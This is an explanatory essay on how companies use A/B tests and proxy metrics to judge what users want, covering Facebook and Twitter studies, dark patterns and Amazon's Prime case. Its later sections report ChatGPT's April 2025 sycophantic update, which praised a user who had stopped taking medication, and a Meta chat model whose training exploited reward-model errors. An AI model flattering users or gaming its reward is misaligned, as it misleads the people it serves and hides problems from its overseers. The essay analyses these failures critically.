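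Chance can produce a false match even here. If the treatment group happens to contain a few more heavy users, it will have more clicks this week and more visits in three months, whatever the treatment does. Across many tests with small effects, clicks will seem to predict visits. Sigerson and colleagues note that if analysts reshuffle users at random, so that no test has any real effect, they still find strong relationships between metrics. One remedy is to split each test's users in half and compare the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on visits in the other. A chance surplus of heavy users in one half doesn't make a surplus in the other more likely, so only real effects will match.

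A proxy also has to respond to small changes, and this tends to conflict with accuracy. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023), also from Google, found that the more sensitive a proxy was in the short term, the less well it detected changes in the long-term goal. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, gives an example from Netflix, where one programme of experiments tries to increase an outcome that he calls plays. Across 15 past tests with 50 treatment groups, about 60% of the groups had a significant effect on clicks, but only about 25% had one on plays. Clicks respond more readily, but they are less closely tied to long-term use. Chou therefore combines them:

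Blended effect = a × effect on clicks + (1 − a) × effect on plays

The best weight for clicks depends on the size of the test. With fewer than about 2 million users per group, plays are so noisy that clicks should get all the weight. At 5 million, the typical size, clicks should get 52%, and at 25 million only about 10%.

Chou's simulations also show why relying on a proxy alone is risky. Some changes raise clicks but not plays, and a company that looks only at clicks will count such a change as a success if its test detects the extra clicks. Larger tests detect them more often, so they produce more of these false wins. Larger tests don't have this problem when the metric is the real goal.

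Even a proxy that predicted past results well can fail once teams start trying to raise it. One expert at the workshop gave a hypothetical example in which changes that brought people back after 7 days had also kept them using the product after 60. A team could then raise the 7-day figure by sending everyone a notification on the seventh day. People would open the app that day, but it would be no more worth using, so the 60-day figure might not move. This failure is an example of Goodhart's law, and a company can detect it only by continuing to run some long experiments. The experts generally thought that a proxy learned from one kind of change, such as notifications, shouldn't be trusted for another, such as ranking.

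### Why long experiments are difficult

Running a test for longer doesn't always make it more precise. For most metrics it helps, because more users arrive. For sessions per user at Bing, Kohavi and colleagues found that it barely did. The uncertainty in the percentage change is roughly proportional to

(standard deviation / mean) / √n

where n is the number of users. Over a month n grows, but so does the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, as frequent and occasional visitors draw further apart. The two almost cancelled out. To measure sessions per user more precisely, Bing had to put more people into the test each day.

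Small changes in retention are just as hard to detect. Suppose 95% of a service's subscribers stay each month, and a better recommendation algorithm would raise this to 95.05%. The variance is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, the same as for the shop with the stock notice. By the rule of thumb, the test needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0005² = 3.04 million subscribers per variant, which few services can spare for one test.

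Retention effects also develop slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that a change to a social media feed can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect starts at zero and follows a curve like Google's, a one-week test would measure about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%.

People who leave during the test can also distort the result. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, simulated a streaming service that adds an ad between streams, starting from the real clicks of 41,768 users. Ad clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the estimated long-term effect was 0.02, so the change looked harmless. But the ads were also driving people away, and once the researchers counted the clicks those people would have made, the total effect was −0.70 per user. The simulation assumed that the ads would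 drive people away, so it can't show how often this happens. Short tests, such as those lasting two weeks, can also mislead because they mostly include frequent users and miss anyone who doesn't visit in that time.

Long tests also require engineers to keep the old version working, and if the new version is better, the control group goes without it for months. In the meantime, a company may keep updating the treatment, or its algorithm may keep learning from new data, so that after a year the test measures the effect of a series of changes. These difficulties help explain why so few companies publish such tests, and why a handful of results from Google, Facebook and Pandora are so influential.

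### Habit and lack of alternatives

A year is long enough for people to learn that their notifications are pointless or that their search results have got worse, so their later behaviour is better informed than their first clicks. But it still may not show what they want, because habit or a lack of alternatives can keep people coming back for years. Someone may keep a streaming subscription because they forget to cancel it, or open Facebook every day because their running club organises everything there.

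An experiment also compares two versions of the same product. The woman's running club, her friends and ten years of her photographs are on Facebook whichever version she gets. If she returns more often to one version, that is some evidence that she prefers it. But if both versions take up an hour of her evening that she would rather spend reading, the experiment could show no difference between them after two weeks or even two years. To find out whether she would rather be reading, a company would have to ask her, or see how she feels after some time without Facebook.

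## Experiments that compare what people do with what they say

Several experiments have compared people's behaviour with a second measure, such as their survey answers, the limits they set on their own use, or what they choose when the options are clear. The two measures often disagree, by much more for some products than for others, and it isn't always obvious which is closer to what people want.

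### A month without Facebook

Researchers can learn whether people would rather spend their time differently by paying them to stop using a product and seeing what happens. Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues did this in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020). Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they asked 2,743 Facebook users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. Among the 61% who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a random group to deactivate and used the rest as a control group.

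Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day. They spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news but became less politically polarised. Surveys showed that their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small effect. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average.) After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than the control group did and wanted less money to give it up again.

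These results seem to conflict. People who demand $100 to give up Facebook for a month presumably value it, yet those who gave it up were slightly happier. Perhaps people overestimate how much they will miss it. They asked for less money after a month away, which supports this explanation. But they still wanted to be paid, and a question about happiness may not cover everything they lost. For example, a woman who doesn't hear that her running club has moved a session may be in a good mood and still want her account back.

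The sums are also hard to interpret because people generally ask for more money to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. And the well-being result doesn't cover the 39% who asked for $102 or more, and they probably had the most to lose.

### Limits people set for themselves

Deactivation is all or nothing, but many people would rather cut back on social media than quit. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) studied about 2,000 American smartphone users and paid one group to reduce its use of social media, web browsers and YouTube for three weeks. Use fell by 39% while the payments lasted and stayed below the control group's for weeks afterwards, which suggests that these apps are habit-forming.

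Another group got a tool for setting daily time limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to set limits, but the tool cut their use by about 16% over 12 weeks. This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave something up by setting a limit. Someone who was happy with all the time she spent on Instagram would have no reason to limit it.

The researchers used both results to estimate a model of habit and self-control, and concluded that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. A person who spends 60 minutes a day on social media would spend about 41 if she could keep to her own plans. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, both the payments and the limits brought people's screen time closer to what they called ideal. Participants also reported losing less sleep and procrastinating less on their phones.

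The 31% figure depends on the model, since the limits themselves reduced use by only about half as much. That difference is plausible because Allcott and colleagues found that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, and someone who doesn't expect to be tempted will set a loose limit. In a policy brief, *Digital addiction* (2026), they recommend that governments consider measures to help people act on their long-run preferences.

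If the estimate is right, about two thirds of social media use does not come from poor self-control, so time spent is a fairly good sign that people want to use these apps at all. It is a worse guide to whether a particular change helps them, because an A/B test measures the minutes the change adds, and users could want none of those even if they want most of the minutes they already spend.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

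A limit applies to a whole app, so it can't show which posts a person would rather not have seen. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked people about individual tweets. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm picked for them. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown.

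Participants answered questions about all these tweets, mixed together in random order. The questions covered the emotions of the tweet's author, the participant's emotions, and whether the participant wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
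|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People liked the algorithm's choices very slightly better overall but liked its political tweets less. The engagement-ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about their opponents (0.17). It made readers happier as well as angrier, by 0.12. Even so, Twitter had found in its own A/B tests that people spend more time on the site with this feed.

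The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that they said they most wanted to see. This feed was happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than the engagement-ranked one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side. A conservative would have seen fewer attacks on conservatives but about as many attacks on liberals. If Twitter had ranked tweets by what people said they wanted, they might have heard less from those they disagree with.

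Some readers will think this is a good result because people got the feed they wanted, while others will think a democracy needs its citizens to hear opposing views whether they want to or not. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy by changing how they ordered tweets with the same score. There were many of these, because people could only answer yes, no or indifferent, and the researchers had ordered them at random. When they instead put the less hostile of the tied tweets first, the feed had much less hostility towards the other side and didn't show people more tweets from their own side.

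The loss of opposing views may not happen everywhere. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues in which ranking by stated preferences showed users less content from people of their own race or religion than ranking by engagement did. One possible reason for the difference is that people favour their own race or religion on impulse, but favour their own party deliberately and would defend that choice if asked.

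The result for the third feed is also more tentative, because that feed was exploratory, while the researchers had planned the comparison of the first two in advance. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the algorithm had picked for engagement, so it may have had few polite tweets from the other side to include. Participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also spent about half an hour rating tweets, and some may have stopped answering carefully.

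### Sign-ups that people would have declined

The case for trusting behaviour over survey answers is weaker when a company can change the behaviour by making the choice harder to understand. Dark patterns are interfaces that mislead people or wear them down. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) tested how well they work.

About 2,000 Americans filled in an online survey and then received an offer of identity-theft protection for a monthly fee. They believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers charged no one and explained the deception afterwards. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group saw a mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and required extra steps to decline. A third group saw an aggressive version with more screens to get through.

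Strahilevitz's slides for the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) give acceptance rates of 11% for the plain offer, 26% for the version with mild dark patterns and 42% for the one with aggressive dark patterns. The aggressive group's rate falls to 37% if people who quit the survey are counted as refusals. Assuming that the dark patterns put off no one who would have accepted the plain offer, 15 of the 26 percentage points in the mild group came from people who would otherwise have declined, as did 31 of the 42 in the aggressive group.

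Tripling the monthly fee did not significantly change how many people accepted. If sign-ups had reflected how much people valued the protection, the higher price should have put some people off.

The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild one produced no such backlash. A company that used complaints and abandoned sessions as guardrail metrics would therefore probably reject the aggressive version but still launch the mild one, which more than doubled sign-ups. People with less education were more susceptible to the mild version, so the average effect would understate the effect on them.

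Dark patterns also work on real websites, though they don't explain everything people agree to. In a preliminary paper, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) describe a browser extension that randomly varied the pop-ups asking people to accept cookies. Hiding the other options behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while changes to the visual design had less effect. But people accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the pop-up was fair. They may not have minded the cookies, or may have wanted the pop-up to go away.

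### Amazon's tests of a clearer page

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, collected detailed evidence of what happened when Amazon tested clearer wording. Its *Amended Complaint* (2023) accused Amazon of enrolling millions of people in Amazon Prime, a subscription that includes fast delivery, without their consent. Customers paying for something else saw a page with a prominent button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a free trial of Prime, which became a paid subscription unless they cancelled.

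According to the complaint, Amazon tested several changes on a small group of US customers in 2018. In the test version, the button read "Start your 30-day FREE trial", and the link for refusing read "No Thanks" instead of "Continue without fast, free shipping". The page also stated the price and the automatic renewal outside the small print. Sign-ups fell, and Amazon dropped the changes. The public version of the complaint omits the size of the fall.

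In 2019 a senior vice-president at Amazon told the Prime team to improve the page only "while not hurting signups". Amazon made similar changes across the US in September 2020. Subscriptions fell again, and by the end of the year the company had decided to restore the old page.

The dispute inside Amazon was partly about the overall evaluation criterion. The company judged the Prime team by the number of subscribers, and a separate design team partly by how many customer frustrations it eliminated. Both teams saw the same test results but recommended opposite decisions. An internal memo from 2020 also criticised Amazon's experiments for comparing each clearer page with the existing one. If the existing page had signed people up by confusing them, a clearer page would look like a failure.

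A fall in sign-ups doesn't prove that the lost sign-ups were unwanted. The new button no longer mentioned free delivery, for example, so some people who would have been glad to have Prime may not have signed up. Other evidence makes it less likely that this explains the whole fall. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) describes Amazon's own surveys, in which many people who cancelled said that they had signed up by accident. It also mentions evidence that many people who started to cancel but didn't finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, so they probably didn't want the subscription.

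Amazon disputed much of this. Several employees testified that only a small number of people had enrolled by accident, and the company's experts said that customers understood the pages. *Amazon Heads into FTC Jury Trial Over Prime Cancellation Claims* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports that Amazon also argued the FTC would misinterpret its internal documents. According to the complaint, Neil Lindsay, an executive then responsible for Prime, offered a different defence, saying that people who joined without knowing it would see what a great programme it was and stay. Some people probably did come to like a subscription they hadn't chosen, but customers who haven't noticed the charge on their cards also stay, so the number of subscribers doesn't show how many people like Prime.

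In September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting people's billing details before telling them Prime's terms. He left a jury to decide whether the terms were clear and whether customers had given informed consent. Amazon settled days after the trial began, before the jury reached a verdict. The FTC announced a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and Amazon agreed to add a clear button for declining Prime.

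### Using what people say to rank a feed

Users would not tolerate being asked about every post in their feed. Companies that want to use survey answers therefore ask a small sample of people whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict the answers, and apply its predictions to everyone's posts.

Cunningham and colleagues (2024) spent a day discussing such signals with experts from seven large platforms and several research institutions. They concluded that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back, but that adding predicted survey answers and measures of a post's quality can bring them back more often. Survey answers therefore seem to contain information about what people value that clicks and time spent don't contain.

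The review also explains why these signals remain secondary. Survey answers are scarce and vary in quality. Few people use controls such as a "show less" button, though the choices of those who do tend to agree with survey answers. Changes to ranking also rarely affect overall satisfaction or well-being enough for a normal-sized experiment to detect. A company can therefore easily show that a change reduced the time people spend on its product, but it will struggle to show that the change made them more satisfied.

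Ordinary controls are also crude. If somebody presses "show less" under a video of a politician shouting, the company can't tell whether she is tired of politics, that politician or the shouting. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a system at Meta that lets people be more specific. A language model reads the post and suggests reasons that fit it, which the user can pick with one tap. The system adds her choice to a written profile of what she wants more and less of, and another model scores how well each new post fits the profile. It removes posts that clearly conflict with the profile and ranks the rest like this:

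Final score = α × fit with stated preferences + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Suppose α is 0.5. A piece of celebrity gossip has a predicted engagement of 0.6, but the user has asked for less gossip, so its fit is −0.4 and its final score is 0.1. A recipe with a predicted engagement of 0.3 and a fit of 0.7 scores 0.5 and ranks first. If α were 0, the gossip would rank first.

Meta tested the system for several months on adults in the US and Canada. People dismissed 1.70% fewer posts, disliked 2.74% fewer, and consumed 0.16% more content on new interests. In another version of the test, Meta added the more specific buttons but didn't change the ranking. People clicked the buttons, but dismissals and dislikes didn't change significantly. The benefit therefore came from acting on what people said, and a feeling of control wasn't enough by itself.

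The existing ranking models largely did not account for these requests. Xu and colleagues compared posts that matched what people had asked for with posts that didn't. The models predicted almost the same chance that someone would press "show less" on either kind, with a very slightly higher chance for the matching posts.

The improvements are small, partly because few people give this kind of feedback and everyone else mostly gets the ordinary feed. For example, if those who gave feedback had accounted for a tenth of all dislikes, a 2.74% fall overall would mean a fall of about 27% among them. It is also unclear how much better people thought the new feed was, because dismissals and dislikes are behaviour too, and Xu and colleagues report no survey of people's satisfaction.

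### Why the survey may be wrong

When behaviour and survey answers disagree, the survey may be wrong, because most people ignore surveys and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose that 800,000 of a site's million users are satisfied and 200,000 are annoyed. If 1% of the satisfied users and 3% of the annoyed ones answer a survey, the company gets 8,000 happy answers and 6,000 unhappy ones. It will conclude that 57% of its users are satisfied, when the true figure is 80%.

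Random assignment removes some of this error. If annoyed people are three times as likely as others to answer in both the control and treatment groups, the company can still see which group is more satisfied, even though both figures are too low. It can't rely on that comparison if the change affects who answers. A treatment that drives annoyed people away, for instance, may leave fewer, happier people to fill in the survey.

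People who do answer may misremember what they did or say what they think sounds good. Their answers can also be aspirational. A man might tell a news app that he wants more coverage of local government, then scroll past every article about the council to read about football. Under the formal model of conflicting preferences, he is giving in to impulse, and the app should help him by showing less football. But he may like football and believe that a good citizen ought to be interested in the council. The app would record the same answer and clicks either way. Approval given in the moment can also be wrong, as when people rate a flattering chatbot highly.

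A gap between words and actions is easier to interpret when people have to give something up to act on what they say, or when several independent measures agree. The case against Amazon's old page is fairly strong because several measures agree: clearer wording lowered sign-ups, people said they had joined by accident, and many of those who failed to cancel didn't use the service. The evidence that people didn't want Twitter's political tweets is weaker, because it consists of one answer per tweet from people paid to fill in a survey.

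A company that wanted stronger evidence could adapt the experiment with time limits. The news app could give the man a week with more local government news and a week with more football, then ask him on Sunday to choose his feed for the following week. He would have tried both, and he would choose without a match report in front of him. If he picked football, the company would have good reason to stop showing him council news.

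## Two chat products tuned on live user signals

An engineer at Bing or Etsy had to think of a change before testing it. When a company trains a chat model on live user signals, the training can produce changes that nobody proposed. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered people, after training it partly on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI says it never meant to do this, and it withdrew the version within days. Meta spent 15 months training chat characters to keep people talking, and has published a much fuller account of its results than OpenAI has. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, trains on whether programmers accept its suggestions, a signal closer to what they are trying to do.

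### Thumbs ratings in ChatGPT's training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Training combines several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight OpenAI gives each one shapes the resulting model. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

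Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether to spend his savings on a shop that sells painted pebbles, and training combines two signals, with a weight of w on the thumbs:

Combined score = (1 − w) × primary signal + w × thumbs signal

| Answer | Primary signal | Thumbs signal | Combined, w = 0.2 | Combined, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
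| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the frank answer until w passes 0.375. Above that, it favours the flattering answer, even though the primary signal still ranks the frank one higher. OpenAI's account doesn't include the real weights.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings of single answers. Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers to the same question, whereas a single thumbs-up might reflect the answer, the user's mood or the kind of question. Lambert thinks this reward model was probably too easy to exploit, because reinforcement learning with several rewards tends to raise whichever is easiest to raise. He also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. Thumbs ratings always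 come from that person, and a user who asks about his own idea has a stake in hearing that it is good.

The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI had tested these changes separately and each had looked beneficial, but it thinks they may together have tipped the model into sycophancy. Only tests of the combined model could have revealed this, and their results looked good too.

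### Metrics against testers

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times. They report that the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. This was controversial among researchers, who cared more about impressive demonstrations. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

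For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to chat with a model before launch, which it calls a "vibe check". The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, in which some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off but worried more about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. In both accounts, the model had good metrics and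 OpenAI launched it despite testers' unease.

The history of A/B testing gave OpenAI some reason not to let a few employees' unease overrule a test. Managers had been wrong about Bing's ad headlines, and experts had been wrong about which web pages would win. But ChatGPT's testers were judging whether the answers were good, rather than predicting what users would do, so a higher return rate couldn't prove them wrong about that.

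The A/B test was also a weaker check than it seemed. OpenAI's tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Training had just pushed the model towards answers that get a thumbs-up, so good ratings in the test would show mainly that the training had worked. A more independent check would have used a measure that played no part in training, such as asking people a week later whether ChatGPT's advice had been good. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy.

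### Complaint and rollback

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users noticed immediately. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Nolan (2025) reported that people spent the weekend posting examples of the chatbot's excessive enthusiasm. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes two alarming examples. In one, ChatGPT endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. In the other, a user who had stopped taking medication reported hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking so clearly.

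By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring GG, a version from late March, which took about 24 hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made the chatbot sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had brought improvements in maths, science and coding.

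It isn't clear why people in the A/B test liked a version that drew so many complaints. The people who complained may not have been typical, and most users may have been happy with HH. Users may also enjoy flattery at first but tire of it after many answers. It may also matter that people in the test couldn't see one another's conversations. A woman who is told that her business plan is brilliant may believe it until she reads online that ChatGPT has said the same to many other people. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to distinguish between these explanations.

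Lambert raises the possibility that HH was a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test may have been right about the average conversation. People who wanted help with a spreadsheet would have been slightly better off, and their many small gains would have outweighed the serious harm to a few people in every metric.

Lambert also rejects the popular theory that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering on purpose. He had spoken to people who train models' behaviour at several companies, and found that they weren't thinking about user retention. That is compatible with the Times's reporting. Trainers may not think about retention, but it still influences which model the public gets if managers choose among finished versions partly by how often users return.

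### Looking for a rare harm

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025. After August that year, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Neither figure shows that ChatGPT caused these symptoms, since some people would have had them anyway. An A/B test could in principle determine whether it did.

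Suppose a new version doubles the rate of a harm like this, from 0.07% to 0.14% of users. The number of cases in an A/B test would be roughly as follows.

| Users per variant | Cases in control | Cases in treatment | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 14 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 70 | 140 | 28 |

With 10,000 users per variant, the expected gap of 7 cases would not be statistically significant, and the test has only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the doubling. With 100,000, the test would almost certainly detect it. The rule of thumb for sample sizes gives about 34,000 users per variant for 80% power, if the variance is calculated from the average of the two rates, and ChatGPT has more than enough users for that.

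Smaller increases take many more users to detect. If the new version raised the rate by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%, the test would need about 2.4 million users per variant. Across 800 million users, that increase would be 56,000 more people.

All of this assumes that the company can recognise each case. Suppose its software detects every real case but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. With 100,000 users per variant, it would flag about 1,069 users in the control group and 1,139 in the treatment group. Chance alone moves the gap by about 47 in either direction, so a gap of 70 is no longer significant. With this many false alarms, a test with 100,000 users per variant is about as useful as a perfectly accurate test with 10,000.

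A larger test can't detect a harm that nobody records. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but weren't yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. The company did record return visits. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. They describe people who came back every day and talked for hours. Such users would have raised both the return rate and the time spent, so their crises would have looked like success on OpenAI's dashboards.

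### New launch rules and a familiar goal

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality. It committed to doing this based on testers' judgement, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before launches. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also planned to let some volunteers try new models early and give direct feedback, and to explain known limitations when it announces an update.

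The first rule would have stopped HH if managers had been willing to apply it even when the metrics looked good. Testing for sycophancy is also useful, but it catches only a problem that the company already knows about. None of the commitments stops the company from training on thumbs ratings or using return visits to decide whether to launch.

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating than GPT-4o, and experts who compared the two judged it safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Their complaints make it harder to read the April backlash as proof that people don't want warmth or praise from a chatbot. One reasonable response is to let people choose the chatbot's personality, and OpenAI did introduce that option.

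OpenAI also still had business reasons to increase use. In October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and shared a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". This reasoning again relies on revealed preference, but people also return to a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear.

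In December Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that his memo told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", including one-click feedback. Altman believed that OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on this feedback and could now benefit from it. He had some reason to try again, because internal dashboards showed that training on the feedback had significantly increased daily use. But daily use had also risen with HH, so the dashboards alone couldn't confirm that OpenAI had solved the problem.

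OpenAI has since reported, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, that its daily and weekly user counts keep reaching record highs. But it missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). Neither fact shows how much the company now relies on user signals in training, or how those signals have changed ChatGPT's answers.

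More evidence may come from the courts. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on sycophancy and user retention. In October eight states sued. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits extend the states' earlier campaign against social media to AI. The states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging so that people would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that it has built industry-leading protections for young people, along with parental controls and break reminders, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The FTC's case against Amazon made details of the company's A/B tests public, and the states'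 cases could do the same for ChatGPT.

### How Meta trained for engagement

OpenAI described one failed update in a blog post. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, covers fifteen versions of a model and includes results for the disappointing ones. The model plays characters that users create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025.

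Meta wanted to increase engagement, but a training algorithm can't optimize engagement directly. Training requires calculating how a small adjustment to the model would change the score, and nobody can calculate how it would change the number of people who come back next week. Meta therefore trained reward models to stand in for engagement. The most important one learned from trained annotators, who picked the more engaging answer from each pair. Smaller models predicted what users would do next, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

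For each new version, Meta collected recent conversations, updated the reward models and had candidate chat models write several answers to the same messages. It used the highest-scoring answers as training examples and then applied reinforcement learning. Finally, it ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compared two metrics:

Engagement breadth = the average, over everyone in the group, of the share of days on which they engaged

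Engagement depth = the group's total engagement ÷ the number of people who engaged at all

Meta defines breadth and depth slightly more generally, but gives daily participation and total messages sent as examples. For example, in a group of four people over one week, Ana chats on seven days and sends 70 messages, Ben chats on two days and sends 10, Cara chats on one day and sends 4, and Dan never opens the app. Breadth is 10 active days out of a possible 28, or 36%. Depth is 84 messages divided by the three people who chatted, or 28.

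If Cara gets bored and never starts, breadth falls to 32%. Depth rises to 40, even though nobody sends more messages, because the remaining two are heavier users. A new model can therefore raise depth by putting off casual users, which is why it matters that Meta reports both metrics.

The table shows how each metric changed in the eight public releases. The last two columns give the reward model's win rate, which is how often it scored the new model's answer above the old model's for the same message. Meta calculated this rate separately for messages from the public and from internal testing.

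| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public messages | Win rate, internal messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

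Meta reports that seven of the eight releases raised both metrics, but its own figures show that six did. Breadth fell slightly with version 8, and depth fell with version 12. Only four releases raised both metrics by a statistically significant amount. The gains are still large for a mature testing programme, compared with the tiny average improvement from a successful experiment on Airbnb's search engine. But they come from short tests, as Google's first results on ads did, and Meta reports no holdout that would show whether people were still chatting more after six months.

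Some of the gains came from new features. In version 9, users could ask a character for a picture, and this raised breadth by 1.7%. From version 10, characters also sent unrequested pictures when the model judged that they would enrich the conversation. Meta says these pictures were the main reason for version 10's gain. People may have enjoyed them, or an unexpected picture may simply prompt a reply. Seven days is also short enough that much of the effect could have been novelty.

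### Why version 12 failed

The reward model scored version 12 highest of all the releases. On messages from the public, it rated version 12's answers higher 70.7% of the time. But in the A/B test, depth fell by 2.9%, which was only just statistically significant, and breadth barely changed.

Meta attributes this to training that exploited errors in the reward model. A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it learned from. As training moves the chat model away from them, it makes good answers more common, but also answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. The reward models were also fairly inaccurate to start with. On live chats from later batches of data, they matched annotators' judgments only 50% to 55% of the time, little better than chance. Even the most recent one matched them on only 65% of live chats overall.

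There was a warning before the test, as version 12's win rate under the reward model was only 43.7% on messages from internal testing. Meta now watches for disagreement between this win rate and the one on public messages, and tries to keep both below 65%. It credits this ceiling for the recovery of later versions, but the evidence for the ceiling is thin, because versions 11 and 14 did very well with win rates of 66.5% and 68.1% on public messages. The gap between the two win rates looks more informative. It was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for every other release, though one failure isn't much to base a rule on.

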